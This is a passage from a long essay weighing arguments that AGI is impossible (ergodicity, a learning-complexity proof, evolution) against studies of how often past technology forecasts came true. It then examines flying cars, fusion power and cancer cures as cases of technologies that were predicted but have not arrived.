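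The problem they describe is real, and engineers call it distribution shift. But a non-ergodic process can still be predictable. Suppose someone picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then tosses it forever. Averaged over all possible runs, half the tosses are heads, but any single run is all heads or all tails. The process is therefore non-ergodic, yet anyone who sees the first toss can predict every later one.

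Peters's gamble is also easy to model. A player who works out the odds can choose to stake only a quarter of their wealth each round. Their wealth then rises by 12.5% after a win and falls by 10% after a loss, for a typical gain of about 0.6% a round (√(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006). Landgrebe and Smith accept that the averages are easy to calculate in this simple case, but say that real complex systems are different because they lack recurring patterns. If so, the impossibility rests on that claim about human life, since ergodicity alone does not establish it. The lack of a guarantee that a machine will perform well also does not mean that it will fail.

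### Their answers to two theoretical objections

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which says that a network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that suitable settings exist, not that training on finite data will find them, and that it applies to a fixed function over a fixed range, whereas people face an open and changing world. Their reply is fair, because the theorem rules out the objection that networks are too simple to represent the behaviour but doesn't show that anybody can build AGI.

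The other objection, from physics, rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to this principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, though for quantum systems Deutsch had to assume a quantum computer. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it and do whatever it does.

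Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproved conjecture. They also say that a simulation would require the equations and the exact initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that, but this seems to be a practical limit on only one way of building AGI, copying a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith describe the difficulty as "in-practice unobtainability". They believe that no mathematics people create will ever overcome it, whether people write the model by hand or let a training algorithm find it, but they do not derive this from a theorem.

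In their last reply, they write that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. They concede more here than they seem to notice, because a person's life is also a single trajectory and no person can predict an open environment either. A machine that lived through one such trajectory as well as a person does would be as intelligent as a person.

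### Whether people escape the same argument

Landgrebe and Smith assume that a machine must model the whole system behind human intelligence to match its performance. In support, they point out that damage to part of the brain, or a drug, can disrupt a person's thinking. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not that every other design needs the same ones. A petrol car needs spark plugs, for example, but an electric car does not, and Samuel's checkers program beat him without modelling his brain.

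Landgrebe and Smith can answer that draughts is a logic system, with fixed rules and a fixed board, and that conversation is not. In an earlier paper they argued that AI models cannot emulate dialogue, because speakers keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions. However, chatbots now hold long conversations. Landgrebe and Smith class them as partial models of a complex system, which capture things like mostly correct syntax. But a chatbot that helps someone mend a truck has to get more than the syntax right. If partial models can do this much, we can't work out how much further they can go from a general statement about complex systems.

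People also learn from a limited past and then meet situations that nobody has met before. If a limited sample of a non-ergodic world could never prepare a learner for the future, people could not cope with the future either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence.

The brain is a physical system that can respond to new situations, so Landgrebe and Smith, as materialists, have to say what it has that no computer could have. They answer that nobody can describe it mathematically. But developers do not write down a theory of conversation before they train a chatbot. They set up a learning process, and much as Turing expected, they often cannot explain the result. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model, only a huge and implicit one. That is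 true, but they still need to show that no such network, however developers train it, could respond to new situations as well as a brain does. Their argument about sampling does not show this, because it would apply to brains as well.

(They also point to practical skills that people exercise without being aware of them, and say that no training data for such skills could ever exist. Robots, however, can record their own successes and failures, and people acquired these skills by practice too.)

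### What their case against benchmarks leaves unexplained

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks, arguing that the questions may have been in the models' training data, that some tests contain errors, and that companies tune their systems to do well on the tests that everyone reports. These criticisms are sound, and OpenAI gave up a popular coding benchmark because of such faults. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years. They recommend better tests, including secret questions, questions that change every month, and measures of real work.

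Landgrebe and Smith caution that a faulty test does not show that the ability it was supposed to measure is absent. They also acknowledge that models keep improving, though less dramatically, on tests designed to resist contamination, but they do not explain this improvement. If high scores came largely from remembered answers, most of the improvement should disappear when the answers are new.

They do make a testable prediction, which is that machines will fail on tests with fresh, secret and constantly changing data because machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because nearly every long message a person types is a new sequence, and chatbots routinely answer such messages. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail in unfamiliar kinds of situation.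 GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 count against that, as do AI solutions to previously unsolved mathematical problems.

Landgrebe and Smith would have to say that puzzles and proofs are logic systems too, and that the failures will come in open-ended human affairs. But then they cannot also rely on the evidence they cite from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). This Apple study found that models' accuracy collapsed on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs under fixed rules. Such a puzzle is clearly a logic system, so failure there is no evidence that complexity is the obstacle. The freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index are closer to open-ended human affairs. Models still fail at most of them, though the best score rose steeply in about a year. The failures are compatible with the impossibility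 thesis, but the thesis gives no reason to expect such a rapid rise.

### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues also try to establish a mathematical barrier. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists in principle, but they claim to prove that nobody could feasibly find one by learning from data.

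Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many examples as they like of situations (s) and human behaviour in them (b), free of errors, and can use any learning method, present or future. The program they are looking for has to behave in a human-like way only slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in s. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, guessing succeeds half the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). Here n is the length of the situation's description, and the margin may shrink as n increases, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia needs to find such a program only with some small probability.

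The proof works by connecting this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Someone receives examples of questions and yes-or-no answers, along with a promise. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that this problem is intractable, which means that the work required grows out of all proportion as the problem gets larger. (Results of this kind depend on an unproven assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept.)
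3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the examples and test the resulting programs on new ones.
4. If the best program beat chance, the answers must be predictable, and if none did, they must not be. The learning method would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible.

So Dr. Ingenia has no fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like. They think that today's systems impress people because the tests are lenient, and that stricter tests reveal errors that no amount of progress will contain. They begin this discussion with Lovelace's warning against overrating a new machine, replacing the Analytical Engine with "AI", and leave out the part about undervaluing it.

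Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in the proof, which he describes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He observes that the examples are supposed to describe human behaviour, but in the step that uses Perfect-vs-Chance they can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that nobody can learn.

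Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, a trivial task.

Human behaviour, unlike an arbitrary pattern, has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A learning method can use such structure through its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The kind of network that first did well on ImageNet has a bias that suits natural images. There may be no bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, or there may be one that people will never find, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof of either.

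He also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, perhaps including some that scramble information so thoroughly that no learner could recover the rule from inputs and outputs alone. But people have small working memories, so they usually do such work on paper, and a record of the intermediate steps could make the rule much easier to learn. No learner could learn to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, but people can't do that either, so we can infer little from this about human-like intelligence.

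Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute van Rooij and colleagues' claim to have proved AGI infeasible. The advantages they give Dr. Ingenia make the task easier in some ways, but they also allow arbitrary patterns, which may make it much harder, so the advantages do not make the proof valid. Guerzhoy says he has not proved AGI feasible either, and he agrees with them that nobody has shown it to be inevitable.

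Children learn human behaviour from a few years of experience, which is another reason to doubt that it is unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution has given children brains suited to the task. If so, how hard it is to produce human-like intelligence depends partly on how hard it was for evolution to produce it.

### What evolution shows

Human beings evolved, so physical processes can produce human-level intelligence without anyone designing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued from this that engineers can probably produce it too before long. Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

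*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a flaw in the argument that because evolution produced intelligence, building it can't be very hard. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. We therefore can't tell directly from our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily or required extreme luck. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes produce anyone to observe them.

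How much the effect matters depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers still dispute. Some hold that we should reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. This favours theories on which many observers exist, and so the view that intelligence evolves easily. Others say we should reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist, which would make the details of evolutionary history matter more.

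Some of those details suggest that much of the process was not a fluke. Crows, elephants, dolphins and octopuses all developed sophisticated mental abilities in lineages that separated long ago, so evolution got from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals several times. Shulman and Bostrom caution that the common ancestor of these animals may already have had some rare and crucial feature. And no other species has reached the human level, though that may be partly because people drove their closest competitors to extinction.

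The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence did not depend on hundreds of very unlikely steps. Suppose it required n such steps, one after another, and that they all happened while Earth was habitable. The chance that they were all complete within the first fraction x of that period is then about xⁿ. People appeared when roughly four fifths of the period had passed. With seven steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, which is not especially surprising. With 100 steps, it is about 2 in 10 billion. The same model implies that at most one of these steps occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

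Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it. The effect bears only on how hard intelligence is to produce, since human brains prove that a physical system can be intelligent, even if they evolved by luck. But a brain is not a digital computer, and someone who agrees with Penrose could accept all of this and still deny that a program could be intelligent.

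Something that was easy for evolution may still be hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the development of immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom doubted that this would save enough computation for the approach to work. Their estimate applies only to engineers who try to repeat evolution. The developers of today's chatbots train them on text that people have written, so they can use what evolved brains have produced without having to evolve one.

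## How often past technology forecasts came true

The sceptic's case rests mostly on the record of past forecasts, since nobody has yet shown that a machine must fall short because people made it. Several researchers have measured how often such forecasts came true, and found success rates from 14% to 76%. The rates vary partly because some forecasters did better than others and partly because the researchers counted differently.

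Every count of correct forecasts depends on who chose the forecasts, who judged them and what the judges accepted as correct. A forecast is *realised* if its event has happened, whatever the date. It is *on time* only if the event happened within a stated margin of the forecast date. If someone in 1970 forecast a machine for 1990 and it appeared in 2010, the forecast was realised but not on time. The same is true if the machine appeared in 1975, but then the forecaster underestimated progress.

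### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the 20th century. Because the list is complete and has a single deadline, anyone who scores it has to count the failures, which people tend to leave out when they recall old forecasts.

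Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities score all 100. Each worked independently, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, and used a five-point scale:

1. A remarkable prediction that has come true
2. A good prediction that has come true
3. Something that might happen but has not happened yet
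4. A wrong prediction
5. A prediction so wrong that one wonders what the authors were thinking

About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average score was 2 or lower. This rule is demanding, because a forecast that got a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from the eighth would average 2.125 and fail. A forecast also failed whether the innovation was merely late or will never come. But some forecasts, such as the one about new techniques for keeping physically fit, were worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would refute them.

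The highest-scoring forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many applications. The lowest-scoring were human hibernation (for hours or for months), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and a cheap, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%.

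Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected much more. They wrote that some responsible opinion gave each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser, who was by then studying long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to arrive. If so, they were very overconfident. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time, while Kahn and Wiener were right less than half the time.

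Muehlhauser has doubts about this reading because many of the forecasts are so radical that he finds it hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of them to come true. Perhaps Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95% of the items each had a great likelihood of happening, which might be as low as 65%. They also denied that the book was an attempt to predict the future. But he leans towards the harsher reading because Kahn and Wiener separately listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was likelier than everything on this one, each of the 100 main forecasts had to have a probability above 83%.

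That last step is uncertain, because Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the shorter list was less likely on the whole. But even if they gave each innovation a 65% chance, they would have expected about 65 to arrive, so they were too confident either way.

### Early, late and never

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and recorded when the predicted events happened. These dates show whether missed forecasts were too early or too late, which a count of hits does not. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and chose 17 documents for their rigour and relevance, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. Mullins's team, at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, dropped one document that had no forecasts of its own. In the rest,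 they found 761 forecasts specific enough to check and established what had happened for 435. They looked for two independent sources in each case, and a senior analyst reviewed the findings.

The team called a forecast a success if its event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date:

|year it happened − year forecast| ≤ 0.3 × (year forecast − year of the forecast's publication)

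If someone in 1990 forecast an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Technology was close to the average, with 47 successes out of 128 (37%), while demographic forecasts reached 41% and economic ones only 18%. (The successes by field add up to 147, not 152, so the figure for technology may be slightly too low.)

The 63% failure rate for technology includes forecasts of events that came earlier than predicted, so it is not the share of forecasts that promised too much. In 1964, for instance, experts consulted by the research institute RAND expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984. This counted as a failure because the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins suspects that in such cases the checkers misunderstood what the forecasters had in mind, but either way, these failures are little evidence that people expect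 too much of technology.

The study's figures for events that happened at any date, including 12 extreme cases that Mullins left out of the statistical tests, allow a fuller breakdown of the 435 forecasts:

- 152 events (35%) happened on time.
- 96 (22%) happened, but too early or too late to count.
- 187 (43%) had not happened when the team checked.

So about a third of the failed forecasts were wrong only about timing. Mullins does not give this breakdown for technology alone, but NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology* (1976) gives some idea. Of its 37 checked forecasts, 15 (41%) came true on time and 26 (70%) came true at some point.

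For the events that happened, Mullins also compared the actual year with the year forecast. Events forecast from expert opinion happened an average of 6.3 years earlier than forecast, while those forecast by extrapolating numerical trends happened an average of 0.6 years later. Across all methods, weighted by the number of events, the average was about one year earlier than forecast. Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late.

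This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the average error leaves out events that have not happened. If someone forecast a machine for 1990 and it still doesn't exist, the forecast is wrong by decades but doesn't affect the average. Suppose the 96 mistimed events split evenly, with 48 forecast too early and 48 too late. Adding the 187 events that had not happened to the first group gives 235 of 435 forecasts (54%) that were too early, against 48 (11%) that were much too late. In this sample, then, forecasters overestimated progress more often than they underestimated it.

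Even so, not all of the 187 were too hopeful. In 1975 NASA's forecasters expected that by 2000 a space mission would need to send back at least 30% less data than in 1974. This never came true, because the volume of data grew enormously. The planners of the Skylab space station, launched in 1973, intended the whole mission to generate about 5 gigabytes, whereas the Terra satellite, launched in 1999, sent back 194 gigabytes a day. Many of the economic forecasts were growth rates for a fixed period, so they could not come true later.

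### Trends, experts and guesses

Mullins found that forecasts extrapolated from numerical trends came true on time in 38 of 80 cases (48%), compared with 10 of 61 (16%) for forecasts based on expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, however, so the 16% may reflect that study more than experts in general.

Mullins compared these rates with random guessing, which assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast t years ahead, the on-time window is 1 + 2 × 0.3t years wide, so a 20-year forecast has a 13-year window and a random guess has a 13/59 = 22% chance of success. The average chance over all horizons from 1 to 36 years is about 21%.

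Mullins reports that every method beat this guess, but the test shows only that no method did significantly worse, and expert opinion scored below the 21% benchmark. That benchmark is too high in one respect, because it assumes that every event eventually happens, when only 57% did. It is too low in another, because it includes short horizons with narrow windows, although every forecast in the study looked at least ten years ahead. Correcting for both gives a guesser a success rate of roughly 14%. The trend forecasters did far better than that, and the experts did about the same.

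*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, covered about 300 technology forecasts and also found numerical methods more accurate. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's later figures don't support the conclusion about experts. In those figures, only about a third of the forecasts based on expert opinion came true at any date, compared with two thirds of those based on numerical trends.

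The two studies also disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that in the study by Fye and colleagues, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead came true, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Mullins found almost no change, with 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% at longer horizons. Both studies used a 30% margin that grows with the horizon, which makes distant forecasts easier to hit, so the margin is unlikely to explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the studies drew on different documents, and Open Philanthropy had chosen Mullins's for their rigour. The base rate for long-range technology forecasts can therefore more than double depending on whose forecasts a researcher collects.

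Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the subject was unrelated to it. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

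Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate a technology's effects. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007), a review of five decades of American forecasts, found that the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of expectations, while companies adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters expected.

### When one working example is enough

The highest success rate comes from Kott and Perconti's own study of military forecasts. Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Philip Perconti was its director. They chose five works from 1990 to 2000 that described the weapons of 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, the findings of an army project and a novel. After removing vague statements, they had 81 forecasts. Ten senior army scientists, working separately, each judged the forecasts on subjects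 they knew.

The judges counted a technology as available if it met any of three conditions in any technologically developed country by 2020:

- A complete system had passed its tests and demonstrations.
- Somebody was offering it for sale.
- Somebody was using it in operations, even experimentally.

The judges could also give partial credit. Most gave half a point, for example, to the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges.

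The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College, gives 76% as the lower end of the accuracy range.

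Kott and Perconti's rule is much easier to satisfy than Mullins's. They counted a forecast as correct if a single working system existed anywhere in the world, even if it had appeared 15 years early. The rule measures capability and ignores adoption, which makes sense for weapons because armies often wait for a war before they buy. The test was harsher than necessary in two ways. Kott and Perconti rewrote forecasts that a technology was possible if research went well as unconditional predictions, and they published their results in 2018, two years before the deadline. But the authors and judges all worked for the army, which develops such technology, and the study's conclusion that long-range forecasts can guide research spending suits people who manage research.

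The gap between physical and information technologies is partly due to which forecasts were on the list. The lowest-scoring category, weapons aimed at targets in plain sight, scored 0.50, but its nine forecasts include two contradictory pairs. One forecaster said that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, while others said that an aircraft would carry a laser able to shoot down another aircraft. The other pair is a similar disagreement about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the category could not have scored more than seven out of nine.

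Kott and Perconti also cite a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, who checked experts' forecasts about mental health care 30 years later. In 1981 the experts predicted that nine developments would occur and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18 (72%). That is encouraging but not conclusive, since coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in 20.

### Science-fiction writers and Ray Kurzweil

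For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had not become famous for being right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He had the firm Arb Research score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of that non-fiction, and hired contractors to help with the scoring. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then looked at predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

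Asimov was right in 11 of 15 predictions about what technology would be able to do (73%), Clarke in 85 of 167 (51%) and Heinlein in 14 of 34 (41%). Together they were right in 110 of 216 (51%). These figures leave out 43 predictions that the scorers found ambiguous or near misses, and if all of those count as wrong, the combined rate falls to 42%. All three writers did worse once Karnofsky added predictions about the economic and cultural effects of technology (Asimov's rate dropped from 73% to 44%), which agrees with Wise's finding.

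Some of the hits were forecasts that something would not happen. In 1964 Asimov said that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel also counted as a hit. Such forecasts may show good judgement, but they are not examples of people building what they had imagined. One of Clarke's misses was his 1949 prediction that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

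Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" but acknowledges that there is no clear standard for a good or bad one. He had a stake in the answer. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that futurists have a poor record. Still, he makes a useful distinction. Past forecasters were often far too sure of themselves, but that doesn't mean they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, yet 45% of their list came true.

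Ray Kurzweil did worse, at least over the longer term. Karnofsky cites two projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between true or weakly true and false or weakly false. His predictions for 2019 were false or weakly false almost three times as often as they were true or weakly true, and 52% were outright false.

### Why computing did better, and whether AI belongs with it

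Three of the studies found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others. Albright attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when computers were steadily becoming more powerful and cheaper. Falling costs also sustained the trend by making it cheaper to innovate, which allowed more people to learn and contribute. Kott and Perconti found the same pattern in military technology but consider the reasons far from obvious. Fye and colleagues found it for computers, robots and other autonomous machines, but could not explain it from their data.

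But the computing forecasts may have been easier because more of them involved extending technology that worked. Businesses already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" required only wider adoption, while human hibernation required a discovery that nobody had made. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely they thought each of the 100 innovations was, so we can't tell how much of the 80% was foresight.

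AI arguably belongs on computing's side of that line. It runs on computers, and a forecast of how much computing power a developer can buy in five years clearly belongs in Albright's successful group. Developers also now have working systems to improve, which they lacked when Kahn and Wiener wrote, and those systems have quickly got better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Forecasters can plot the price of a calculation and extend the curve, but nobody has such a curve for AGI. Kurzweil's results for 2019 illustrate the problem, since many of his predictions relied on growing computing power to deliver particular abilities by particular dates. Test scores are closer to the target than prices are, but extending their trend only forecasts future scores. An AGI forecast therefore seems less likely to come true than the 80% Albright found for computing, but more likely than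 a forecast of hibernation. The record of forecasts about AI itself is a better guide.

### What the counts imply for the claim

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Came true, or in the process of doing so | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Average score of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% (computing and communication about 80%) |
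| Fye and colleagues | About 300, all on technology | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, all fields | 435, at least ten years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 35% (57% at any date) |
| Mullins, technology | 128, at least ten years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, for 2020 | Available in any developed country, with partial credit | 76% (information 87%, physical 65%) |
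| Karnofsky, technology | 216 by three writers, at least 30 years ahead | Scorers judged it correct | 51% |

These studies support the claim that technology tends to arrive later than people expect. Most forecasts failed in every study that required them to be on time, and more forecasts in Mullins's sample predicted events too early than too late. But the tendency has many exceptions and varies widely between fields, so it is wrong to say that technology always arrives late.

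The evidence gives less support to the claim that people never build most of the things they imagine. Roughly half of serious written forecasts came true within a few decades, or more if a single working example counts. Forecasts not tied to a fixed date or period can still come true later, so their share can rise but not fall. Forecasts are a favourable sample, because people also imagine a great many things they don't think likely enough to forecast. The claim may well be true if it covers every passing fantasy, but then it has little bearing on AGI, which many researchers have seriously forecast.

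None of these studies counts the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most profound limitation of their own work. It matters even more for the claim that imagination always runs ahead of technology, since every invention that nobody imagined beforehand is a counterexample. Wise also found that predictions of a continuing status quo were no more accurate than predictions of change.

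## Technologies that never arrived and technologies wrongly ruled out

Counts of old forecasts show how often people were wrong but not why. The reason matters because a machine that costs too much may arrive once somebody finds a cheaper way to make it, while one that breaks a law of physics never will. Sceptics about technology cite flying cars, fusion power, the cure for cancer and, more recently, meat grown without animals. Their opponents cite the eminent scientists who said that people would never fly or get power from the atom. Each side picked its cases to make a point, so neither list gives a base rate. But the cases help show what stopped the technologies that failed and what the doubters missed.

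### Flying cars

In 1924 the magazine *Popular Science* told readers to expect flying cars in 20 years. The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew one in 1949, a small car with detachable wings called the Aerocar, and US regulators certified it in 1956. Mullins's rule would allow six years either way on a 20-year forecast, so by that rule the prediction came true on time. But Taylor built only about half a dozen Aerocars, and hardly anyone bought one. Agar and colleagues recall the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that we wanted flying cars and got Twitter instead, but that complaint is really about adoption.

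The Aerocar needed a runway and a licensed pilot. A car that could rise straight up from the street would not need the runway, but hovering takes a great deal of power. Rotors hold a machine up by pushing air down, and the least power that can do this is

P = √(W³ / 2ρA)

where W is the machine's weight in newtons, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area the rotors sweep. For a machine of 1,500 kilograms with rotors that sweep 10 square metres, P is about 360 kilowatts, and real rotors need more. A car of the same weight uses roughly 20 kilowatts on a motorway. The formula doesn't forbid flying cars, but it makes them expensive to run and noisy unless the rotors are very large, and then the machine no longer fits in a street.

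Regulators add to the cost of flying cars by requiring trained pilots and safe distances between aircraft. Most people who might have bought one already had good substitutes in cars for short trips and airliners for long ones. Several companies have flown newer designs, and Slovakia certified one, Klein Vision's AirCar, in 2022, but flying cars are still a novelty at the end of 2026.

### Fusion power

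Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control this release within two decades. At the end of 2026 no power station runs on fusion. Investors still expect fusion power fairly soon, and Agar and colleagues mention a venture-capital firm whose roadmap has commercial plants running by the 2030s.

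People released fusion energy with the hydrogen bomb in 1952. The difficulty is getting more energy out of a controlled reaction than the whole plant uses. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule, and the fusion reaction released 3.15 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light.

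If a better laser turned 10% of its electricity into light, one megajoule of light would take 10 megajoules of electricity. If a turbine then turned 40% of the heat from fusion back into electricity, the fuel would have to release 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 megajoules to break even, a gain of 25. Later shots at the facility achieved gains above four. A power station would also have to repeat the shot several times a second, for years, at a price that competes with gas or solar power.

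Supporters of fusion often blame its delay on a lack of money. In 1976 American planners drew up schedules for several levels of funding, and at the lowest level they thought a practical reactor might never come. Actual budgets later fell below even that. The shortfall explains part of the delay, but more money might still not have produced a reactor, because the planners' schedules may have been as hopeful as Bhabha's. Governments also had less reason to hurry while coal, gas and ordinary nuclear reactors supplied their electricity.

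### The cure for cancer

Overoptimism about cancer continued after the early 1970s, when researchers hoped to defeat it within five years. In the 1990s Judah Folkman, a medical researcher, found that certain drugs could cut off the blood supply to tumours. James Watson, who shared a Nobel prize for the structure of DNA, reportedly said in 1998, "Judah is going to cure cancer in two years." (Watson later wrote to the New York Times, which had printed the remark, that he remembered the conversation differently.) As Agar recounts in Project Syndicate, Watson admitted two years later that he had been wrong, then gave Folkman another two years. Folkman himself claimed only that he could take good care of mice with cancer.

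In 2020, Agar judged that the most notable result of Folkman's discovery was bevacizumab (Avastin), a drug that modestly extends some patients' lives at great expense. Doctors also use it and related drugs to save the sight of people with a common eye disease, a benefit that no assessment of Watson's forecast counts.

Agar attributes the disappointment to the way tumours recover. A treatment can look much closer to a cure than it is, because a small fraction of surviving cells can soon regrow the tumour. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells and a treatment kills 99% of them. The ten million survivors need only about seven doublings to restore the tumour, since 2⁷ = 128. If the cells double every two months, this takes a little over a year. Killing 99.99% of the cells only doubles the delay. The survivors are also likely to include the cells that best resist the drug, so the same treatment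 may work less well the second time.

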